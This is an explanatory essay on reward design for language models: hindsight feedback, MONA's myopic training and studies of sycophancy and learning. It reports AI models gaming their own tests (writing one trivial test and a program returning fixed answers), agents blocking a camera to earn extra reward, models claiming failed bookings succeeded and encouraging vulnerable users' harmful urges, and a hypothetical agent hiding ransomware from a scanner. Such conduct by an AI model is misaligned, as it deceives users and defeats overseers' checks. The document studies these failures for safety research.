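The ratings used for training were simulated. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's in 95% of cases. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, because a simulated customer that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten. Majority votes also hide disagreement between individuals. The study with 200 people is stronger evidence because it tested the finished models and didn't depend on whether the simulated ratings were realistic.

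Language-model judges can also favour advice that works badly. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), a judge gave its highest ranking to the system with the worst outcomes on a task that required a series of decisions about when to intervene. That system recommended too many interventions, but in fluent and confident prose. The result comes from one family of judges, one task and the researchers' own outcome measure. The judge rated the advice rather than its outcome, so the result supports showing judges what happened, but a judge that favours fluent prose might still give the outcome too little weight.

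### A single outcome contains luck

Good decisions sometimes turn out badly. Suppose one piece of advice works 90% of the time and another works 70% of the time, and a rater sees one outcome of each. In 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of comparisons, the better advice fails while the other succeeds, so the rater penalises the better advice. Averaging out this luck takes many verdicts, as it does when comparing whole conversations.

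Collecting more comparisons doesn't help when the harm is rare and severe. For example, advice might save the user $10 in 99 cases out of 100 and cost them $5,000 in the other. The user loses about $40 on average, but the advice beats doing nothing in 99% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted to those choices would score it higher. When raters see one outcome at a time, their choices show which option usually turns out better, which may not be the option with the better average. Real life provides only one outcome per decision, but a simulator can run the same decision many times and show the rater all the results.

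People also judge decisions more harshly after bad luck, even when they know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey named this tendency in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), and Aiyer, Kam and colleagues replicated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated a case about a doctor who decides to perform a heart operation that carries a small risk of death. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision 1.66 on average if the patient survived and 0.88 if the patient died.

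Language models can make a similar mistake when they learn from their own results. Nakayashiki (*Lessons from Luck*, 2026) tested 11 models on invented office tasks that they could do with either of two tools. The better tool worked 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. After the better tool happened to fail, a model wrote a lesson for future use. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the full record of both tools, and picked a tool for the next run. It picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

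Some of those choices were defensible, since a recent failure can signal a new fault. The effect was about four times smaller where failures were recorded as independent. Telling the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced the rate only to 7.5%. A neutral instruction, which let the writer say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. Nakayashiki studied written lessons rather than training on ratings, but developers could give raters similar instructions, which would probably help only partly.

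The shopping experiment hardly tests this objection, because the outcome usually depended on a fixed entry in a table. Luck would matter much more in medical or financial advice.

### Harms that the simulator leaves out

A simulator shows the rater only the consequences that its designers or its training data lead it to produce. The dishwasher case is a mild example. A more serious one would be a simulator that simulates a diet's effect on weight but not its side effects. Training would then reward advice that works quickly, even if it harms the user's health. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of causes, and that the same outcome can be worth different amounts to different people.

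A rater who sees no outcome won't see the side effects either, so partial hindsight is often an improvement, as it was in the shopping experiment. But raters might think less about side effects once they have seen a successful outcome, and then a partial simulation could be worse than none.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to simulate a much wider range of consequences in *Beyond Reactive Safety*. Given a piece of advice, their language model generates events that might follow over days, months and years, and estimates how likely and severe each one would be. It then describes how these events would affect particular groups, such as small business owners. The model that gave the advice uses this feedback to revise it, and the researchers train that model to prefer the revised version. They report an improvement of more than 20% on 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to indirect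 harm.

Sun and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't need to share human values because it only predicts events. However, their simulator receives the model's full response, so it lacks the independence that Liang and colleagues rely on. A reassuring response could lead the simulator to predict fewer harms, just as it could reassure a user. A safer design would give the simulator the user's actions but leave out the model's explanation of why they were a good idea.

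### Waiting for real outcomes

Developers can avoid the simulator's errors by waiting to see what happens, and several groups have trained models this way since 2025. Forecasting is the simplest case. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,120 questions about events in the news, using only articles published before each event. A separate model, which never saw the forecasts, checked what had happened. If p is the forecast probability, the reward was log(p) when the event occurred and log(1 − p) when it didn't, so the model's expected reward was highest when it reported its actual estimate. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average squared error fell from 0.247 to 0.179.

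The method also reduces the effect of luck. The model makes four forecasts of the same event, and training compares each one with their average, so a surprising result affects all four alike. Turtel and colleagues used events that had ended before training, so they didn't have to wait for results. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live version that stores each forecast and adds the reward when the event is over. But these forecasts rarely change the events they describe, whereas advice is meant to change what the user does. When the user follows advice, developers see the result but not what would have happened otherwise.

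Commercial systems tend to use outcomes that arrive sooner. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta on how often people had clicked on past advertisements. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, its text had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than text from a model trained to imitate good examples. The researchers say that purchases are the real goal, but they used clicks because purchases are so rare that they make a much noisier signal.

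Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, took conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com that ended in a sale and rewarded a model for ranking the purchased product highly. The share of test conversations in which it ranked that product first rose from 27% to 41%. But a purchase is the customer's decision, not its consequence, and misled customers also bought things in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues. Returns would be a better test of whether the product was suitable, and *Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests using returned items and cancelled bookings as later signals.

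The user's next message arrives sooner still. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses it as hindsight. If a user replies that they had asked for only a yes or no, the method compares the probabilities the model gives to the words of its original answer with and without that complaint in its context. Words that the complaint makes less probable were probably part of the mistake. This works for errors the user notices at once, but a customer who believes a false claim doesn't yet know there is anything to complain about. *Learning through Discernment* recommends trusting users' verdicts only when users can check the result, which would include code they can run but exclude most advice about the future.

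Ratings from real users can also reward the wrong part of a conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in commercial use, found that users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore scored long answers higher than questions. Users also tended to give thumbs-ups at the end of a chat, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the model learned to favour flattery. The developers decided against using its predictions directly as a reward.

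Slower outcomes are harder to collect. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, found that few studies of AI tutors check what students remember later. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, avoided the wait by simulating 90 days at a food wholesaler run by a model. If the model fails to deliver what a restaurant ordered, the restaurant places smaller orders weeks later. Models noted this connection in 21% of the quarters in which customers reacted this way. In only 4% of those quarters did they protect all their customers' orders within three days of the note.

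The researchers then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model by having it continue from situations recorded in earlier runs. On a business it hadn't seen, it withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8, and the share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the true effect could be zero. The model learned to keep its promises to customers but didn't learn to stock enough early in the quarter, so it often had to buy emergency supplies at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

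## The view that short-sighted training is safer

The model that ran the simulated food wholesaler learned to keep its promises because breaking them lost it orders weeks later. The same training would have rewarded anything else that raised the final score, including making the accounts look better than they were. Opponents of longer horizons see this as the main danger. When a reward covers everything that follows an action, training favours actions that set up high rewards later, and some do this by changing the user's opinions or the means developers use to judge the model.

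### Plans that only pay off later

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer didn't want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns a high reward by itself, as flattery often does. In multi-step reward hacking, the high reward depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

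Suppose a tutoring model is scored on the rating a pupil gives at the end of a session. The model could describe an easy topic as very difficult before explaining it. The relieved pupil might then give a higher rating than if the model had just explained the topic. The opening remark receives no reward when the model makes it, but training on the final rating would reinforce it. A rater who knew the topic and judged the opening remark by itself would probably mark it down.

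Plans like this are harder to catch than single bad actions because there are far more possible sequences of actions, and because an early step can make the evaluation of a later one unreliable. Training can also produce strategies that no person understands. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made in its match against Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Rewarding such moves is safe in Go because the rules define winning exactly. When the measure of success is imperfect, a baffling strategy with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the measure, and an overseer may be unable to tell which.

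### Two objectives side by side

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy in state s learns to choose the action a that maximises

r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]

Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the value of the next state, s′. MONA replaces the second term:

r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a)

r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is *non-myopic approval*, an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes this judgement before seeing what the action leads to. The optimisation is therefore short-sighted, but the model can still learn to prepare for later steps if the overseer can see why the preparation is useful.

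Single-turn preference training already comes close to MONA's method. If raters look ahead when they compare two responses, their choices reflect both the immediate quality of each response and its expected later consequences. MONA therefore offers a reason to keep the single-turn horizon, which advocates of longer horizons regard as a defect.

MONA loses little performance if the overseer has good foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, a model trained with MONA follows the best policy for the whole task. This is Murphy's calculation for the first treatment, with the overseer supplying the benefit-to-go. If approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the model does at least as well as the expert. Real overseers will fall short of both standards, and the model will perform worse as a result.

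Their main theorem is about what each objective gives a model an incentive to control. It uses a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which others. The model has an incentive to use an action to control a variable if a path of arrows runs from the action, through that variable, to a reward that counts towards the action's score.

| Variable | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
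| State that the action directly produces | Incentive | Incentive |
| Reward or approval for the action | Incentive | Incentive |
| All later states | Incentive | No incentive |
| All later rewards | Incentive | No incentive |

The proof follows the arrows from an action to the next state, then to the state after that, and so on to the last reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, that reward counts towards the action's score, so the agent has a reason to control every state on the way. Under MONA it doesn't count, so this path gives the agent no reason to control those states.

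The second row of the table is an important exception. Approval is a reward, so the model still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that an action will turn out well. The theorem also covers only the incentives that training creates, and a model may have learned bad behavior elsewhere.

### Tests that almost any program could pass

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a task in which a model helps set the standard for its own work. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem in plain English, wrote ten tests that each paired an input with the correct output, and then wrote a program to pass them. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

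A second copy of Gemini graded the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The grade for the tests had one-tenth the weight of the program's reward.

An invented example shows why the horizon matters. Suppose a set of varied tests and a set of trivial tests each earn 0.1 because all their tests are correct. The model's program passes 80% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones.

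| | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Score that trains the test-writing step: ordinary | Score that trains the test-writing step: MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tests | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Trivial tests | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training passes the program's reward back to the test-writing step, so it favours trivial tests. MONA scores the tests only on their own grade, which is the same for the trivial set and the non-trivial set.

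The researchers trained ten models with each method, using identical rewards. After 300 to 400 training steps, models trained with either method were better at programming, but the tests they wrote already differed. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of each word, a model from ordinary training tested only single words and an empty string, while a MONA model also tested whole sentences and single letters.

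By about 500 steps, ordinary training had led to open reward hacking. Asked to sort a list of numbers, the model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Later, the ordinarily trained models settled on repeating one test ten times and returning a fixed answer. They scored higher than the MONA models on the tests they had written themselves, but lower on the researchers' good-quality, held-out tests.

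The grader never had to recognise the cheating, which is the strongest point in MONA's favour. But the task had only two steps, and the researchers had told Gemini to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. They think this subtly affected what the models tried. The steps were also unusually easy to separate, because nobody needed to foresee much to grade a set of tests usefully.

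### A camera and two boxes

The researchers studied longer plans in Camera Dropbox, a small grid world. In the standard version, an agent on a four-by-four grid can push two boxes towards a hole in one corner. It earns a point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box falling in, so the agent should earn one point and stop. But if the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can then push both boxes into the hole and earn two points. Even if this takes 30 extra moves, the agent loses only 0.30 for them.

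Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so only an agent whose horizon reaches the second box has a reason to do it. The researchers calculated approval from the value function of a policy that pushes in exactly one box. With this approval and a horizon of one step, the agent learned the intended behaviour. As they lengthened the horizon, the agent became more likely to block the camera.

They then added random errors to the approval to imitate a less reliable overseer. The agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but at some horizons it still did well without blocking the camera. With no approval at all, it also needed a longer horizon to learn the task. Very unreliable approval was worse than none at preventing the hack. In a version where the agent needed several boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe. A developer could rarely use this fact directly, because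 they would have to know in advance how complicated the hack was.

To check whether MONA worked only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack, the researchers started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA replaced this policy with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn that behaviour from scratch.

The approval in these experiments came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried a more realistic substitute. Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of the agent's behaviour, one to predict whether it would end in the intended result and the other whether it would end in reward hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

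| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so they confirm the published result without repeating the training. The third row is new but hard to interpret, because Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. An agent that seldom pushes a box into the hole has little chance to cheat, so the absence of hacking may be due to weak training, as Heath acknowledges. With longer training, the agent could learn either to do the task properly or to cheat. The experiment does show that a usable approval signal is hard to build even for a four-by-four grid.

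### Manipulation within one or two turns

A short horizon doesn't prevent manipulation that earns reward immediately. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to imitate the top-rated sixteenth and avoid the bottom sixteenth.

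| Conversation | Turns that the feedback covered | Behaviour that training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | 1 | Encouraging harmful urges, such as drinking or theft |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreeing with extreme views |
| Booking a ticket | 2 | Claiming that a failed booking had succeeded |
| Advice about a risky action | 2 | Leaving out the drawbacks |

In the first two cases, the model doesn't need a long-term plan, because the simulated user wants encouragement or agreement and rewards it in the same turn. MONA wouldn't help if its approval came from the same user.

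The case about risky actions is closer to what MONA is meant to prevent. For example, a user who was unsure whether to start gambling might go ahead after reading the model's first message. The researchers had arranged for the action to feel good at first, so the user gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. Training on the whole conversation credited the first message with those ratings. Williams and colleagues admit that this arrangement is unrealistic, but some real users might respond similarly.

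The model also learned to target the users who rewarded harmful encouragement. When they made up only 2% of the users in the therapy-style chats, it learned to encourage them harmfully and behave properly with almost everyone else. It could identify them because their profiles described them as gullible. In another version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster.

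Extra turns made it easier for the model to target vulnerable users. When the opening message gave only faint clues about the user, the model struggled to tell vulnerable users from others in one-turn conversations but had no trouble in two-turn ones. In a further test, the opening messages were identical, so the model could learn who it was talking to only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. A longer conversation can therefore increase the risk by revealing more about the user, as well as by giving early messages time to take effect.

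Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps. Harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with horizons of one or two steps, but training was unstable, and they concluded that their method wasn't good enough at optimising over many turns. They expect better long-horizon training to produce more manipulation, but these results don't settle whether it would.

Attempts to detect and correct the problem only partly succeeded. When another language model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking model stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of booking. Models trained on the therapy-style chats often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. All the users were simulated, so these results show what such training can produce but not how often it would do so with real people.

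The evidence from real users also concerns very short horizons. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's developers rejected two signals as direct rewards: thumbs-ups on the latest response, and whether the user continued the chat within ten minutes. Their main reward model, which scored single responses, also caused problems in version 12. On users' conversations, it scored the new version higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, but in a week-long trial the depth of users' engagement was 2.9% lower than with the previous version. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

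Developers can also lengthen the effective horizon without changing the reward. Meta scored one response at a time in training but compared new versions by users' engagement over seven days. If developers keep the versions that hold users' attention longest, they select for effects that no single response's score includes. This selection is much weaker than training because it involves only a handful of comparisons, but a theorem about the training objective doesn't cover it.

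*Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, treats the short horizon itself as a cause of harm. On this view, training on immediate preferences rewards agreement and reassurance even when they leave the user worse off later. The paper cites a news report about a user whose late-night speculation with a chatbot turned into days of continuous conversation, while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated. One case can't show how training contributed, but it illustrates how a series of replies that each please the user in the moment could do serious harm over time.

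### Approval before the outcome, or feedback after it

MONA's rule that the overseer must judge an action before seeing its result conflicts directly with hindsight feedback, in which raters first see a real or simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues order the possible ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and whether the action would help.
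2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast.
4. The overseer finishes the task in an accurate simulator, and the result determines the approval.
5. The agent finishes the task in the simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

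The test-writing experiment used the second method. *CollabLLM* and REFUEL, which score a response by letting the model continue the conversation with a simulated user, are closest to the fifth. *Iterative Policy Optimization* is closest to the sixth, because it learns from the recorded results of complete conversations. In all three, later events determine the score, so they aren't myopic in the sense that matters here, even though they update the model on individual responses.

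In the theorem's diagram, making approval depend on later states adds a path from the action, through those states, to the approval, so the incentive to control those states returns. Farquhar and colleagues found in an experiment with loan applications that reward hacking reappeared when a frozen model finished the task and its result served as the approval. Similarly, in the test-writing task, trivial tests would again score best if a frozen programmer wrote code for the model's tests and the pass rate became the approval.

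Even a very accurate forecast can cause this problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice that trivial tests lead to a high pass rate and forecast a high score. The overseer would then approve of the tests without understanding why the forecast was high. Approval has to reflect how useful the overseer judges the action to be, not how well it will score.

Liang and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that a chatbot can raise its rating by misleading the customer who rates it. They instead score the chatbot on an outcome simulated independently of what it told the customer. The table compares the two kinds of score on the earlier example of an exaggerated claim about a television and on the test-writing task.

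| | Judged before the outcome | Judged by the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated claim, rated by the customer who believed it | 0.90, so training favours it | −0.60, so training penalises it |
| Trivial tests, graded only for correctness | Same as varied tests | Higher than varied tests |

Each method works in the case its inventors chose. In the shop, the customer's forecast was unreliable but the outcome was easy to check, because the television either had the required feature or didn't. In the programming task, the grader could judge the tests reasonably well, but the outcome was unreliable because the model had written the tests that measured it.

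But the overseer can be someone other than the customer. Someone who could see the product table would know that the television had only a 20% chance of being suitable, and would score the exaggeration −0.60 without waiting for the purchase. An informed overseer who isn't exposed to the sales pitch can therefore correct the same mistake that an overseer with hindsight would. Hindsight adds something only when the outcome reveals facts that no available overseer knows, or when informed overseers are too expensive.

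Hindsight feedback depends on more than an independent simulator. The chatbot's words still affect what the customer buys, and this is harmless only if the reported outcome covers everything that matters to the customer. The dishwasher that the chatbot left out is an example of the harm that can result when it doesn't. It also matters that the chatbot did nothing after the sale, because an agent that kept acting could influence the later report too.

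Farquhar and colleagues say the flattery that Liang and colleagues address is a single-step problem, and they would rather solve it by helping overseers judge better. Their approach seems safer for an agent that can edit files, tests or reports over many steps. Hindsight seems better suited to a single piece of advice about something the model can't alter and anyone can check afterwards. Neither method suits long-term medical or financial advice well, because overseers can't reliably predict the results and the measured outcomes leave out much of what matters.

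### What MONA gives up

When Farquhar and colleagues published MONA in 2025, they didn't recommend it for that year's systems. They considered those systems too weak, and the stakes of using them too low, to justify the loss of performance. They advised developers to improve monitoring first and correct reward hacking when they found it.

MONA is safer because it keeps a model from learning harmful strategies that people can't follow, but the same restriction also rules out excellent ones. An overseer can't approve of a plan for reasons that nobody yet understands, so a model trained with MONA would probably not have found AlphaGo's surprising move.

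Short-sighted training also doesn't prevent faults that take only one step. A chatbot can still learn to flatter if its overseers like flattery. In the test-writing task, a model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, because that takes a single step. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge. For a very capable system, even one step might do unacceptable damage, and Farquhar and colleagues don't know how short the steps would have to be.

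Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. A model may have a tendency to cheat from earlier training, or may take the first step of a hack because that step is itself rewarded. An agent with a shorter horizon can also collect more reward than one with a longer horizon. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. This makes it difficult to prove that a given horizon rules out a given kind of hack.

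Farquhar and colleagues argue for developing the method anyway because monitoring could fail as systems improve. They imagine an agent that is trained to make money using a computer and discovers that it can do so by emailing ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code. If the developers then penalize the agent for triggering the scanner in ordinary reinforcement learning, it might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the overseer would see no benefit in compressing the code and so would give it no extra approval, even if they had never thought of this trick. The researchers therefore suggest that MONA may already be worth using despite its drawbacks where developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

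## Do people prefer the responses that serve them later?

MONA and ordinary preference training both rely on someone judging a response before its later effects appear. That works well only if people usually prefer the responses that turn out to serve them best.

To learn whether people prefer the responses that serve them later, researchers have to measure both how people rate a response at the time and how they fare afterward, and few studies do both. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of real chatbot use cover millions of interactions but no learning outcomes, while the experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

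Many studies compare people who have a chatbot with people who don't, but preference training compares two responses from a model, so the relevant mistake is preferring the worse response. If a study found that pupils learn less with a chatbot, that would matter to a school, but it wouldn't show that training had favored the worse response.

Paid raters and users may also make different mistakes, because raters judge answers to other people's prompts rather than their own. Only the user can be pleased by flattery about their own life, or lose a skill by letting the model do the work.

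### An update to ChatGPT that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also reinforced their doubts and anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

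The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. A few days earlier, OpenAI said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

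Users' approval also led OpenAI to release the update. A small group of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good too. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage. It later called the release the wrong decision.

This case is directly relevant to training because OpenAI attributed a change in a widely used model partly to users' short-term approval. But the update changed several things at once, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much the thumbs ratings had contributed. Neither statement included measurements of what happened to users who followed the model's advice, so evidence about later effects has to come from other sources.

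### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports three experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read one reply, which either supported the poster or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

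Afterwards, participants rated the advice, how right they had been, and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows the estimated effect of supportive advice, compared with critical advice, on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
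| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People therefore preferred the advice that made them less willing to make amends. The advice also affected the messages they were asked to write to the other person in the imagined conflict. In these messages, 75% of those who had read critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read supportive advice.

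Participants often described the supportive replies as objective, fair or honest. They may have been trying to identify good advice and mistaken agreement for good judgement. Even someone who judges by regret can make this mistake if the reply has changed their view of the situation. Cheng and colleagues also found that supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so readers had less information to correct the mistake. In the second experiment, telling people that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

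The first two experiments are the closest to ordinary rating work. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants in the first received $2.50 for a 12-minute survey and judged advice about someone else's problem. They still preferred the supportive reply, so the preference isn't limited to people with a personal stake. But each participant saw only one reply. A rater in preference training sees two side by side and might notice that only one considers the other person's feelings. The experiments don't test whether seeing both would change the choice.

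The critical advice was also unusually harsh. In the third experiment, the researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have disliked the critical advice because it was one-sided, and they might have rated balanced advice as highly as supportive advice. The researchers didn't include a neutral condition, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval.

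It is also uncertain whether supportive advice served people worse in the third experiment. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous real conflicts, and nobody independently judged who was right, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The study measured their intentions straight after the chat, not whether they later apologised or how the relationship went. The results are good evidence that people rate supportive advice highly and that it changes what they intend to do, but weaker evidence that it harms them over time.

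Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, with human advisers. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the advisers did. When a forum's community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and the comparison can't show which part of their training made them so agreeable.

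### Practice scores and exam scores

Learning is easier to measure than the quality of advice, because a test without help shows what a student can do. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school one of three kinds of help with maths exercises. One group had only their textbook and notes. The other two also had a chatbot based on GPT-4, either an ordinary one or one told to give hints without revealing the answer. The hint-giving chatbot's prompt included correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

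In each of the four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised with their assigned help, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without any help. The following table is calculated from the results in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
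| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam estimate is less precise, and its standard error is compatible with a loss of about 3% to 30%. The hint-giving chatbot raised practice scores by 127% and made no significant difference to exam scores.

Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam than pupils without one, but they didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Pupils who had used the hint-giving chatbot thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it, although they hadn't. Pupils' own reports would therefore have made both chatbots look better for learning than they were.

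Bastani and colleagues think pupils scored lower on the exam because they relied on the ordinary chatbot instead of working through the practice problems. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" The chatbot's mistakes don't seem to be the main reason for the lower scores. It answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, but its errors had little effect on how pupils did on the matching exam problems.

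The trial is good evidence that help can improve today's work while worsening later performance, but it is less clear evidence against training on immediate results. A developer comparing only the two chatbots by practice scores would have chosen the one that gave hints, which also led to better exam results. Practice scores were misleading only when comparing the ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. The hint-giving chatbot's higher practice scores may be partly because it had the correct solutions. A fairer test for training would compare a correct hint with a correct full answer and ask pupils which they preferred.

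Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among adults. They paid 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. All of them then took a 27-point quiz without help, and the group that had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower than the other group. That group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

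Here, though, the group without the assistant found the tasks harder but correctly reported learning more. Both groups enjoyed the work, so a developer could have detected the difference by asking about learning, but not by asking only about enjoyment. The wording of the question may therefore matter as much as when raters answer it. In the delivery experiment, too, asking about immediate outcomes made people more short-sighted.

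How the programmers used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Seven people asked only conceptual questions and averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who let it write all the code averaged 39%. Two who had it write code and then asked questions to understand the result averaged 86%. These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so more motivated programmers may have asked better questions. If the approach itself affects scores, developers could train an assistant to encourage better approaches, but only if the reward covers what the user can do afterwards.

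*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solving logic puzzles could request AI help between two tests but not during them. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse on the second test. The help may not have caused all of the difference, since people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask, but the result shows why frequent use is a poor sign of benefit.

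### Studies in which people liked what helped them

Other trials found that chatbots improved both learning and people's experience of it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked 211 American undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly allowed some students to use AI. All the students then took a test, and about a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, all without help.

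| | Effect of access to AI |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment of the task | 13% higher |
| Test straight afterwards | 6.7 percentage points higher |
| Test one week later | 5.1 percentage points higher |

About three-quarters of the improvement lasted a week. Students who had used AI judged fairly accurately how much it had helped them, and the groups that benefited most thought they had. Students without access overestimated how much it would have helped. Experience seems to have improved people's judgements, which somewhat supports the view that raters can anticipate later effects if they know the task well.

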